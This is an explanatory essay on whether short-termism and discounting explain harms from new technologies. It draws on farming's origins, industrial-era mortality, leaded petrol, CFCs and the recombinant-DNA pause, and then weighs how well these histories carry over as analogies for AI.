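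This matters because people often blame short-termism for harms that companies do to others. Suppose a company can spend 10 billion dollars on a project that will bring in 30 billion in fifteen years. That year the project will also do 40 billion of damage to other people, and the company will have to pay for 1 billion of it. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the company's net return of 29 billion is worth about 14 billion today, which is more than the 10 billion it would spend, so it goes ahead.

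The company ignores the other 39 billion in damage because it is an externality, like most of the damage from the chemical plant. Discounting cannot explain the company's choice, because the damage and the revenue come in the same year and any discount rate shrinks them by the same proportion. A lower discount rate makes the problem worse by giving the company a stronger incentive to build. At a rate of 1 percent, it values its return at about 25 billion.

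Roe (2022), in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, likewise argues that longer horizons in the stock market would have little or no effect on climate change, because a company can look decades ahead and still find it profitable to pollute. Changing that would take a tax, a liability rule or a regulation that makes the company bear the cost of its pollution.

The argument applies less fully to an existential catastrophe, which would also harm the company's owners. That gives them a selfish reason to avoid it, but their own losses would be a tiny part of the total, and rivalry between developers may weaken even that reason.

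### What voters reward

Politicians face a similar problem, since voters can see some kinds of spending much more easily than others. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared election results in American counties with federal disaster spending there. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, such as making buildings safer before a flood or storm. Yet the paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

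A president who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to neglect preparedness, however much he cares about future disasters. It is less clear why voters don't reward preparedness. They could be impatient. If a dollar of spending returned the whole 15 dollars ten years later, a voter who discounted the future at more than 31 percent a year would refuse the deal, and experiments with money often find rates that high. But if the return came after four years, she would refuse only if her rate were above about 97 percent.

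Voters may also not notice the benefits of preparation. Relief arrives while a town's troubles are in the news, but when preparation succeeds, a flood does little damage, and few people will connect that with a grant made years before. Stein's investors have the same difficulty with a manager's hidden investments. Election results alone therefore cannot show whether voters are impatient or unaware of what preparation achieved.

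### Distrust of government

Voters may doubt that a long-term policy will deliver its benefits, even if they know about the policy and care about its results. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, used a survey experiment in the United States to vary how soon a policy's benefits would arrive. People were less willing to support the policy when the benefits came later, partly because they thought later benefits were less certain. This uncertainty was strongly related to how much they trusted the government to deliver.

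Taxpayers often have good reason to doubt that they will get a benefit promised for the distant future. A government that raises a tax today to pay for something in twenty years cannot stop its successors from spending the money on something else. A taxpayer who sees a 3 percent chance of this each year will value the benefit much as if she discounted it at 3 percent a year, even if she cares as much about future people as about people now.

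This gives politicians another reason to choose policies that pay off quickly, since voters are more likely to believe in them. It also means an unpopular long-term policy might gain support if its backers could make its promised benefits more secure, even if voters became no more patient.

### How consistent people make a present-biased group

The explanations so far depend on what investors and voters can see or believe. But a group can be short-sighted simply because some members are more patient than others, even if all of them are well informed, trust one another and never go back on their own plans.

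Suppose Ann and Ben share a village and must choose between a small hall on a given date and a large one a year later. The small hall would be worth 100 units of wellbeing to each of them when it opens, and the large one 135. Both discount exponentially, with each year of delay cutting an outcome's value by 10 percent for Ann and 50 percent for Ben. They agree to choose whichever hall has the higher total discounted value.

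| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a year ahead** | | | |
| Small hall in one year | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Large hall in two years | 109.35 | 33.75 | 143.1 |
| **Choosing on the day** | | | |
| Small hall now | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Large hall in one year | 121.5 | 67.5 | 189 |

A year ahead, Ann and Ben choose the large hall, but on the day they switch to the small one. Ann always prefers the large hall and Ben always prefers the small one, but the strength of their preferences changes. A year ahead, both halls seem so remote to Ben that he would lose only 16.25 units by giving up the small one, less than the 19.35 Ann would gain. On the day, he would lose 32.5 and she would gain 21.5.

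Their joint discount rate starts high and then falls. The average weight they give an outcome drops by 30 percent over the first year of delay, by 24 percent over the second and by only 10 percent over the tenth. By then Ben gives the outcome almost no weight, so nearly all the remaining weight is Ann's. The mathematics is the same as for a person who does not know the risk of losing a reward, except that the average is over people instead of possible risks.

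Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, proved that choices for a group are present-biased whenever its members discount at different constant rates, share an outcome, and have someone choose for them by adding up their utilities. In an experiment, about three quarters of the participants asked to choose on behalf of a group made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

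Rules for combining people's preferences can be time-inconsistent even if they don't add up utilities. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv considered every rule that never picks an option when everyone prefers another. When people differ in patience, any such rule is time-inconsistent unless it makes one person a dictator.

Ann and Ben could avoid the reversal by fixing the weight of each person's wishes at the start and never resetting it. But Ben's wishes would then count for less each year, because he gave the later years so little weight when they made the plan. After ten years, his wishes would have about 0.3 percent of the weight of Ann's. So in the long run, the group could keep to its plans only by letting its most patient member decide.

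Voting avoids this reversal, since people who never change sides will vote the same way on the same two halls. However, Jackson and Yariv show that with more than two options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The result may then depend on who decides the order of the votes.

It is hard to say how often governments postpone things for this reason rather than because an election is near. Laboratory experiments don't settle the question, because the planners in them face no voters and have no successors who might undo their work. The theory does suggest that decisions requiring an immediate sacrifice should suffer most, because a group of this kind will keep putting them off. The same group can still give considerable weight to the distant future. If half its members discount at 1 percent a year and half at 7 percent, their average weight on an outcome a century away is about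 0.19, more than nine times the weight a single person would give it at 4 percent.

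## Did the move from foraging to farming trade long-term welfare for short-term food?

Until about 12,000 years ago, everyone lived by foraging (hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants). Many archaeologists think the move to farming left most people worse off for thousands of years. If they are right, farming may be the oldest case of a transformative technology whose benefits came before its harms.

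Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, counts at least seven populations that developed farming independently. They lived as far apart as China, Mexico and the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to Iraq. Farming spread to other places when people there copied farmers or when farmers moved in.

The move to farming was slow almost everywhere. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) gives dates for several regions. In the Levant, on the eastern Mediterranean, people were gathering and grinding wild grain on a large scale more than 11,600 years ago. By about 11,000 years ago they lived in permanent settlements and stored grain, but 2,000 years later they still hunted and gathered part of their food. In China, people domesticated millet between 10,300 and 8,700 years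 ago and took thousands of years more to depend on cereals. Farming spread fairly quickly through southern Europe, but even there it took about 500 years, or twenty generations.

### Were the first farmers worse off?

The geographer Jared Diamond made the best-known case against farming in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987). He called farming "in many ways a catastrophe from which we have never recovered" and blamed it for inequality, disease and despotism.

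Much of the evidence comes from skeletons. In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of studies from many parts of the world. According to a later review, *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, research in the 1980s showed that people in many places became shorter and had more bone disease when they took up farming. Most later studies found the same, though a few found no loss of height or even a small gain.

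Children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults, so archaeologists use height as a rough measure of childhood health. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, cite studies in which early farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 centimetres shorter than the foragers before them. Early farmers' skeletons also tend to have more porous patches in the skull and more defects in tooth enamel. Both can form when a child is sick or malnourished. Tooth decay also commonly increased. The likely causes are a diet of a few starchy crops and life in crowded villages, close to animals, where infections spread easily. Farmers probably worked longer hours too, judging by how people in recent foraging and farming societies spend their time.

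Skeletons can mislead researchers about the health of a living population, because a cemetery contains only the dead. *The Osteological Paradox* (Wood, Milner and colleagues, 1992) pointed out that a healthier population can leave sicker-looking bones. Bones take time to react to illness, so a child who dies quickly leaves unmarked bones, while a child who survives may carry the marks for life. Suppose famine strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the first, 60 die within weeks and 40 survive with damaged teeth. In the second, 10 die and 90 survive with damaged teeth. An archaeologist who later dug up all 200 would find more than twice as many people with damaged teeth in the village where fewer children died. Average adult height can mislead in the same way, since it falls if more sickly children live to grow up.

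McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, report that most researchers still mention this problem in passing and then interpret the bones as before. But skeletons can provide some evidence about health. The paper describes a study of Ancestral Puebloans, a people of the American Southwest, in which those with enamel defects tended to die younger. In that population, at least, the defects seem to have been a sign of poor health.

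Another difficulty in Europe is that many of the farmers were not descended from the local foragers. DNA from an ancient graveyard in Germany, described in *Ancient DNA Indicates Farmers, not Just Farming, Spread West* (Robinson, 2010), suggests that farmers moved into Europe from the east. If the newcomers had genes for shorter stature, average height would have fallen however well they ate. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that genetically predicted height did fall when farming arrived.

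Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of genes and living conditions on height. For 167 prehistoric Europeans, they compared the height estimated from the bones with the height predicted from DNA. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than the people before them. Adjusting more fully for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.8 centimetres, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Only 23 of the skeletons came from before farming.

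A larger study of 659 individuals, *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025), also found that early farmers were only modestly shorter than the foragers just before them, and that the difference was at least partly genetic. But its genetic scores explained at most 10 percent of the variation in height, so the study could have missed a good deal of inherited difference.

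The pattern also varies by region. Stock and colleagues studied 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that in some regions people had become shorter before farming began. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated local plants over a very long time, height hardly changed. In central and southeastern Europe, however, early farmers' growth suffered and took 6,000 years to recover, according to *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016).

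So farming did not make people much shorter everywhere, and the loss of height in Europe was probably smaller than archaeologists once thought. The new DNA work has less effect on the evidence about teeth and infection, and Diamond's complaints about inequality and despotism do not depend on height.

### Did an hour of farming produce more food?

Even if the first farmers were less healthy, they might have got more food for their work. Samuel Bowles, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, noted in New Scientist (2011) that their illnesses could have come from living close to one another and to their animals. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, Bowles (2011) estimated how many calories people got from an hour of farming and from an hour of foraging. He used data on recent foragers and on farmers with hand tools and plenty of land, along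 with archaeological evidence.

Bowles counted the time farmers spent husking and grinding grain as well as their fieldwork. Husking and grinding sometimes took half or more of the total time. He also included the work that went into grain they kept for seed or lost in storage. By this count, an hour of farming produced about 1,040 kilocalories, or about 63 percent of the roughly 1,660 produced by an hour of foraging.

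Bowles then adjusted for the delay between doing the work and eating the food. He used a discount rate of 20 percent a year, so an hour of work done a year before the meal counted as 1.2 hours. With this adjustment and a small one for risk, farming was 59 percent as productive as foraging. The delay alone reduced the value of an hour's farming by about 6.5 percent. In the same formula, even a discount rate of 100 percent would reduce it by only about a quarter.

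Risk made farming less attractive to groups that depended on it. When one forager has a bad day, luckier neighbours can share with her, but a drought ruins everyone's fields at once. Bowles estimated that this uncertainty was equivalent to losing about 8 percent of output for farmers with two crops and 2 percent for foragers who ate nine kinds of plants and animals.

These figures are rough, and foragers' yields varied widely between populations. But most of the likely errors make early farming look better than it was compared with foraging. Recent farmers have better crops than the first farmers did, as well as metal tools, which the first farmers lacked. About 76 percent of a harvest of modern domesticated einkorn, a kind of wheat, is edible, compared with 46 percent of a harvest of wild einkorn. Farming societies have also driven foragers off much of the richest land, so recent foragers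 probably get less food for their work than prehistoric ones did. Bowles said in WGBH's *Why humans took up farming* (2013) that farming "was not a bargain" overall.

A forager could still have had good reason to plant a few seeds. Suppose an hour on her best wild food yields 3,000 kilocalories and an hour on her worst yields 800. If an hour in a small garden yields 1,000, she gains by tending it instead of collecting the worst food. But each extra hour in the garden means giving up a better wild food, so she stops long before she lives mainly by farming. Bowles finds this a convincing reason for foragers to start farming a little, as many peoples did for thousands of years. It does not explain why some of them came to depend on farming.

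### Why farming spread

Matranga argues that the seasons became more extreme, so hunter-gatherers settled down and stored food for the lean months. Living in one place with stored food then made it easier for them to invent farming. Using global climate data and the dates when farming began, he finds that people were more likely to invent it where the seasons differed more.

Settling down could make sense even if it meant less food on average. A woman who eats 3,200 kilocalories a day for half the year and 1,000 for the other half averages 2,100. If her wellbeing rises with the square root of her daily intake, she would be better off with a steady 2,000.

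She would also have reason to store food even if she were very impatient. An extra mouthful does her about 1.8 times as much good in the lean season as in the good season. Even if a tenth of her store rots, she gains by storing some food unless she discounts the future by more than about 60 percent over six months.

Storing food and planting crops are worthwhile only if the people who do the work can keep what they produce. Mobile foragers probably shared most of their food. In a band of 20 that shares everything equally, a woman who spends 100 hours growing 100,000 kilocalories eats only 5,000 of them, or 50 for each hour of work. Planting would not be worth her time, however patient she was.

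Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi centred a 2013 model on this problem. Farming required private claims to crops and animals, but foragers had little use for private property because most of their food was too scattered or too mobile to defend. Bowles and Choi showed how farming and property could still have emerged together, although this was unlikely in any one place. In a 2019 paper they gave more weight to foragers who had already settled in rich places and treated their stores as their own, and so had a form of private property before they began to farm. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* reported in 2015 on another model, in which groups with property rights were also more likely to take up farming, especially if they were small and slow to change their habits.

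Once a few groups had taken up farming, competition could spread it further. A mother who stays in one place does not have to carry small children from camp to camp, so she can have the next one sooner. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies while their population was growing. One explanation it offers is that their bodies put less energy into growth and more into having children. If a farming population grows by 0.1 percent a year while the neighbouring forager population stays constant, the number of farmers will grow more than sevenfold in 2,000 years.

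Stored grain and livestock also attracted raiders, and Bowles suggests that farmers responded by arming themselves more heavily. With more people and more weapons, they could take over their neighbours' land. In Britain, according to Stock and colleagues, farmers from the continent seem to have replaced the local foragers. Farming could spread this way even if every farmer lived a worse life than every forager, and many of the displaced foragers never made a choice about whether to farm.

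### How population growth closed the way back

Even if farming made life worse, population growth gradually made it impossible for people to give it up. Farming produces less food per hour of work than foraging but much more per hectare, so a region can support far more farmers than foragers.

If the people of a valley that can feed 1,000 by foraging begin to farm, and their numbers grow by 0.1 percent a year, the population doubles in about 700 years.

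| Years since farming began | Population | People the valley could not feed by foraging |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,025 | 25 |
| 100 | 1,105 | 105 |
| 700 | 2,010 | 1,010 |
| 2,300 | 9,960 | 8,960 |

After one generation, the villagers could go back to foraging if 25 of them moved to the next valley. After 700 years, half of them would have to leave or starve, and the neighbouring valleys might be full as well. Nobody would have noticed when it became too late to go back, because the village grew by only about 25 people per 1,000 each generation.

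Any early gain in living standards could also disappear too gradually for people to notice. Bowles analysed 1949 data on the work and harvests of 19 farming families in The Gambia. When a family put 10 percent more labour into the same land, its harvest rose by only about 8 percent. If early farming worked the same way, doubling the population on the same land would cut the harvest per hour of work by about 13 percent. If the doubling took 700 years, the decline would be about half a percent per generation, far less than the difference between a good harvest and a bad one. Nineteen families are too few for a precise estimate, but the decline would have been hard to notice even if it were several times as fast.

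The trap explains why people kept farming, but not why they started. It also closed slowly. In the Levant, people still hunted and gathered a good deal some 2,000 years after the first settled villages, so for many generations they could probably have returned to foraging.

### Does discounting explain any of this?

Discounting doesn't explain well why people first planted crops. A farmer clears the ground, sows and weeds months before she eats, whereas a forager often eats on the day she works. Farming therefore had short-term drawbacks from the start, and in Bowles's comparison, impatience makes people less willing to take it up.

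Farmers had to wait months for a harvest, but many of farming's worst effects were centuries away. These later harms came mainly from a lack of foresight rather than a lack of concern. A woman who planted barley could not have foreseen epidemics, landlords or a valley too crowded for foraging. The Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* makes the same point, that people did not choose inequality and disease when they began to plant fields. Even someone who cared about her distant descendants as much as her own children would have planted, since she did not know what would happen to them.

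Better foresight might not have prevented a long-term loss of welfare, because of the incentives people faced. Suppose a band knew what farming would bring and decided to keep foraging. If the next band took up farming, it would grow and arm itself, and might eventually take the foragers' land. The first band could then lose its way of life whether or not it farmed. Families in a farming village faced a similar problem, because each extra child added only slightly to the crowding of the valley and other families bore nearly all of the harm.

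It is also unclear whether discounting would have led people who could foresee the whole future to adopt farming or reject it. Farming eventually made cities, science and modern medicine possible, and most people in rich countries now live longer than foragers did. Someone who foresaw all this and gave every generation equal weight might have chosen farming despite thousands of bad years. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, she would have given practically no weight to anything 10,000 years away, so she would have judged farming by its first few centuries and rejected it if those were bad. A higher discount rate could therefore have protected people from a long period of harm, but it would also have prevented the benefits that followed.

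The case for calling the move to farming short-termism is weaker than it first appears, though the description may still fit. The first farmers may have gained security or a few extra meals, but they probably did not get more food per hour of work, and the later losses in health varied widely between regions.

### Did farming make people more patient?

Farming may in turn have made people more patient. If people who could wait for a harvest ate better and raised more children, patience could have spread through inheritance. Parents who saw the benefits of waiting could also have taught their children to be patient.

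Oded Galor and Ömer Özak tested this idea in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016). They estimated how many calories a region's climate and soil could have produced from the crops available before industrialisation, and compared this with how much its people today value planning for the future. People from regions with higher potential yields tended to be more oriented towards the long term. This could have been because patient people had moved to fertile land, so Galor and Özak also studied the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. New crops such as maize and potatoes raised potential yields in places where people had settled long before. These changes in potential yield were also linked to long-term orientation.

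They also studied the children of migrants, who grow up in one country while their parents come from many others. Crop yields in the parents' home country still helped to predict the children's long-term orientation. This suggests that families pass patience on, since the children never farmed that land and all have the same laws and banks. The finding does not show whether this happens through upbringing or genes. Surveys of long-term orientation also cover values such as thrift, and do not directly measure a discount rate.

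Studies of living foragers address the original question more directly. Bowles cites experiments among the Mikea of Madagascar in which foragers were more impatient than farmers. Gul Deniz Salali and Andrea Migliano, in *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions* (2015), found that hunter-gatherers in traditional camps were more likely to take a smaller, immediate reward than those who had moved to a town.

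Neither comparison proves that a new way of life made anyone more patient. Patient people may be more likely to take up farming or look for a job in town. Someone in a camp where everyone shares may also see little point in waiting for a larger reward, because she will have to give most of it away. Her choice would then reflect the camp's rules rather than impatience, like that of a forager who decides not to plant because the band would eat her crop.

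Even if farming did teach people patience, it taught them to wait from one harvest to the next. Suppose it lowered a person's discount rate from 50 percent a year to 20 percent. The weight she gave to a meal six months away would rise from 0.82 to 0.91, which might be enough to stop her eating the seed grain. She would still give almost no weight to a harm a century away.

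## What do other technologies with delayed harms show, and do the comparisons carry over to AI?

The first farmers could not have known what farming would do to their descendants. Industrial societies record deaths, measure poisons and debate new technologies in print, so for more recent harms we can ask who knew, when they knew, and who suffered.

### Deaths in the industrial towns

People in nineteenth-century Britain knew that their towns were deadly. According to the Peel Web, a history website, the average age at death in 1842 was 17 for labourers in Manchester, 38 for gentlemen and professional people there, and 39 for labourers in rural Rutland. These averages exaggerate the danger because growing towns had many young children, which lowers the average age at death even if a place is no less healthy. Even so, Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*,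 reports about 35 deaths a year per 1,000 people in Manchester's urban districts around 1840, compared with 21 in the rural districts next to them.

It is less clear that industry was to blame. Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, estimated that life expectancy in large towns averaged only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, lower than in the 1820s. Szreter's explanation was political: local taxpayers in the new industrial towns did not want to pay for sanitation.

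Davenport points out that the supposed fall in the 1830s rests on records from Glasgow alone. She found that average life expectancy in seven large English towns was 33 years in both 1838–44 and the 1860s. More small children died from the 1830s on, but this also happened in rural Devon, and later in Stockholm, which was barely growing. She thinks a deadlier form of scarlet fever was a major cause. The disease accounted for about 15 percent of deaths between the ages of one and four in the 1860s, and 2 percent in the 1890s. Szreter and Mooney contested her conclusions, but *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, a reply to them, used their method and still found no dramatic drop.

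Towns had been even deadlier before the factories. In London in the mid-eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, compared with about 235 in Liverpool and Manchester around 1840.

People knew that living in towns raised the risk of death long before they knew why. John Snow did not trace a cholera outbreak to a water pump until 1854. Chapman, a social scientist at New York University Abu Dhabi, notes that British mortality fell by almost 20 percent between 1851 and 1900 while towns spent much more on water and sewers, though the timing alone does not prove that the spending caused the fall. Before towns spent this money, poor families bore most of the harm, while taxpayers avoided paying for the pipes.

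### Leaded petrol

Warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. In December 1921, engineers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, used company papers to reconstruct what followed. Scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned GM privately. In 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that GM had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data.

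Sales began in February 1923. Midgley calculated that the additive could earn about 36 million dollars a year. DuPont was to manufacture it, and the company's head told his technical director that every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

In October 1924, workers at a refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died within days. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall as dust on Fifth Avenue, as Kovarik recounts elsewhere. At a government conference in May 1925, the companies selling leaded gasoline claimed they had no alternative to lead. They had privately studied alcohol and benzene, and other companies were already selling fuels that contained them.

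In January 1926, a committee of medical experts reported that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, but warned that wider use and longer exposure could prove more dangerous and asked for research to continue. To estimate how much lead people would breathe, a committee member relied on a test by Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. For the next 40 years, the lead industry paid for most of the research. Robert Kehoe, who led it, was also Ethyl's medical director.

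American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in 1975. By then they had evidence that lead was poisoning children, and it also ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and in July 2021 Algeria became the last to stop.

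Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, report that the share of American children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80 percent in the late 1970s to less than 5 percent by the early 1990s. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person.

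Even a more patient company would have had a reason to sell leaded petrol, because the children who breathed the dust could not make the company pay for the harm. In the 1920s nobody had proved that small doses harmed the public, partly because the companies controlled much of the research that could have shown it. Bad incentives can therefore keep people from foreseeing harms, as well as lead them to ignore the harms they foresee.

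### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the late 1920s. CFCs replaced poisonous refrigerants such as ammonia, and nobody at the time had reason to think they would damage the atmosphere. Angrand and colleagues class CFCs with leaded petrol as a promising technology that society adopted without regard for the consequences, which seems unfair to the people who adopted CFCs.

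In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the atmosphere, though nobody had yet observed any loss. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but their use in refrigerators, foams and solvents continued worldwide. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were the cause. The protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but in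 1990 its members agreed to stop using them altogether.

Even so, some of the harm had already happened. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the World Meteorological Organization projected in its 2022 assessment that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

### The pause in recombinant-DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other, genes from animal viruses.

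As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards. The safeguards for riskier experiments included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, as it became clear that the danger was much smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared.

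This is an example of restraint before any harm occurred, though there may have been no disaster to avert. The decision still looks reasonable given what the scientists knew. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, postponing all the benefits of a technology by seven months reduces their value by about 3 percent. A pause of that length is worthwhile if it gives more than a 3 percent chance of avoiding an accident that would wipe out the benefits. Even at 33 percent a year, the corrected average rate in experiments with money, the pause would reduce their value by only about 15 percent.

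### Why some warnings worked

The Montreal Protocol must have succeeded for more than the two reasons usually given, that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and that substitutes were available or within reach. Both conditions also held for leaded petrol in the 1920s, when a single partnership sold the additive and drivers could already buy fuels that used something else.

Companies' incentives also depended on who would profit from the substitutes. Any distillery could make alcohol, so GM and its partners would have lost a very profitable business by switching to it. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could expect to sell their replacements. American producers also feared that the United States would restrict them but not their foreign competitors, so they had reason to support a treaty that covered everyone. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries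 that didn't join, which made it harder for them to gain by staying out.

The biologists had an easier task than the opponents of leaded petrol. They were asking for a delay of months, whereas the opponents of leaded petrol were asking companies to give up the product for good. The biologists also had no products to withdraw or factories to shut down, and many of them depended on the same few funding agencies. A researcher who ignored the letter would have risked her reputation among the people who reviewed her work.

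### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In 1923, stopping leaded petrol would have meant withdrawing it from a few filling stations. By the 1970s, refineries and millions of engines relied on it.

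Discounting makes the dilemma worse because a society that discounts the future cares least about a harm while it is far off, which is when it would be cheapest to prevent.

The dilemma does not always hold, however. Molina and Rowland foresaw ozone loss from chemistry, and Henderson foresaw lead dust in the streets from simple arithmetic. Research can provide some of the knowledge early, if someone pays for it and others listen. Collingridge himself doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well enough, and advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could notice quickly and correct cheaply. The members of the Montreal Protocol partly followed this advice by regularly reviewing the science and tightening the limits, but they could not remove the CFCs already in the air.

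### The argument from past transitions to AI

The May 2026 essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* claims that farming and industry harmed most of the people who lived through their arrival, and that the benefits went to people born much later. Its title refers to the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to earlier technological revolutions. The essay accepts this comparison for the sake of argument and concludes that it is a reason to worry.

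It also lists writing, iron and the combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications as technologies whose early effects were at least plausibly bad. Early writing, for instance, helped palaces and temples collect taxes long before ordinary people could read. Vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration were exceptions, doing good almost at once. The proposed explanation is that a technology that meets a need directly tends to help from the start, while one that changes how people produce things or organise themselves tends to help the powerful first.

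*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the historical record. It argues that two hundred years of great technological advances have not led to widespread job losses or instability, so there is little reason to expect either from AI. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a society can be much better off after two centuries of change even if the change ruined many people along the way.

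In the essay's argument, the costs of a technology come before the benefits, so impatience would make people too slow to adopt it. The usual complaint about short-termism is the opposite, that people take a benefit now and leave the costs for later. Suppose a transition makes life worse by a fixed amount each year for a century, and then better by the same amount forever. A society would accept it only if its discount rate were below about 0.7 percent a year. If the bad period lasted one year, it would accept at any rate below 100 percent.

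According to the essay, people adopted these technologies because the very first effects were good. Farming produced more food, and industry brought jobs and cheap goods. The serious harms came afterwards, and the larger benefits later still. The usual complaint can therefore still apply to the people who made the early choices, even if their distant descendants are glad of the result.

### How well does the analogy hold?

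The historical evidence for the argument is thin. Even if only a quarter of great transitions went badly at first, two chosen at random would both have gone badly one time in sixteen, and these two were not chosen at random, as the essay admits. The longer list came from ChatGPT, which mostly named benefits when asked about near-term effects and gave the harms only in response to a leading question.

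The essay's two main examples are also weaker than they look. The skeletal evidence on early farmers' health varies by region. For industry, the essay relies on a sharp rise in deaths in the mid-nineteenth century, but Davenport found the same rise in the countryside. She also notes that life expectancy in England rose between about 1760 and 1820, while industry and towns were growing fast. British army recruits and prisoners born in the mid-nineteenth century were shorter, which is some evidence of harm, but the claim that industry harmed the vast majority of those it immediately affected is an exaggeration. One reader of the essay objected that deaths had outnumbered births in big cities since Roman times, and that children had always worked.

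AI could also change society much faster. The essay puts the bad period at about 10,000 years for farming and 100 for industry, and suggests that AI's might be shorter still if the trend continues. Two cases are far too few to establish a trend, and a short bad period could still be terrible if it included a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Faster change would leave less time to fix problems. Britain needed decades to give its towns clean water, and the United States took about fifty years to act on the warnings about lead. The essay also allows that very capable AI might solve the problems it causes before they do much damage.

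*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with earlier technologies because AI might change what it means to be human more than any of them did. The essay concedes that the arrival of a new, smarter species might be a better comparison than farming or industry. If so, the history of technology provides little evidence about the outcome either way.

None of these cases has a counterpart to the worst outcome from AI, human extinction. Every transition in the historical record left survivors, because otherwise nobody would be here to study it, so we cannot conclude from the record that a transition is safe. If AI caused human extinction, there would be no later generations to benefit. The hopeful half of the argument, that descendants are better off, would then be false, and the trade-off would not be worthwhile even at a discount rate of zero.

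Some lessons hold even if the analogy as a whole does not. The lead case is a strong reason not to rely on developers for most of the evidence about their own products' safety. It also shows that people may not act on a danger even when experts have described it in advance. The makers of leaded petrol went ahead despite explicit warnings, and AI developers have received explicit warnings too.

A gain for society as a whole can still leave some people worse off. A column in the Irish Examiner raises this concern about a programmer in his late fifties whose firm may soon not need him. The case for the column's proposed remedies, such as retraining and shorter working hours, doesn't depend on whether the comparison with farming holds, because they would help if AI took his job and would cost relatively little if it did not.

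The conditions that made restraint possible apply only partly to AI. A few companies build the most advanced AI, just as a few companies made most CFCs. But nobody has an obvious substitute for AI to sell, and AI developers have far more to lose from a delay than biologists did in 1974, although some developers have paused parts of their work. An agreement that also bound their competitors would reduce that loss, as it did for CFC makers.

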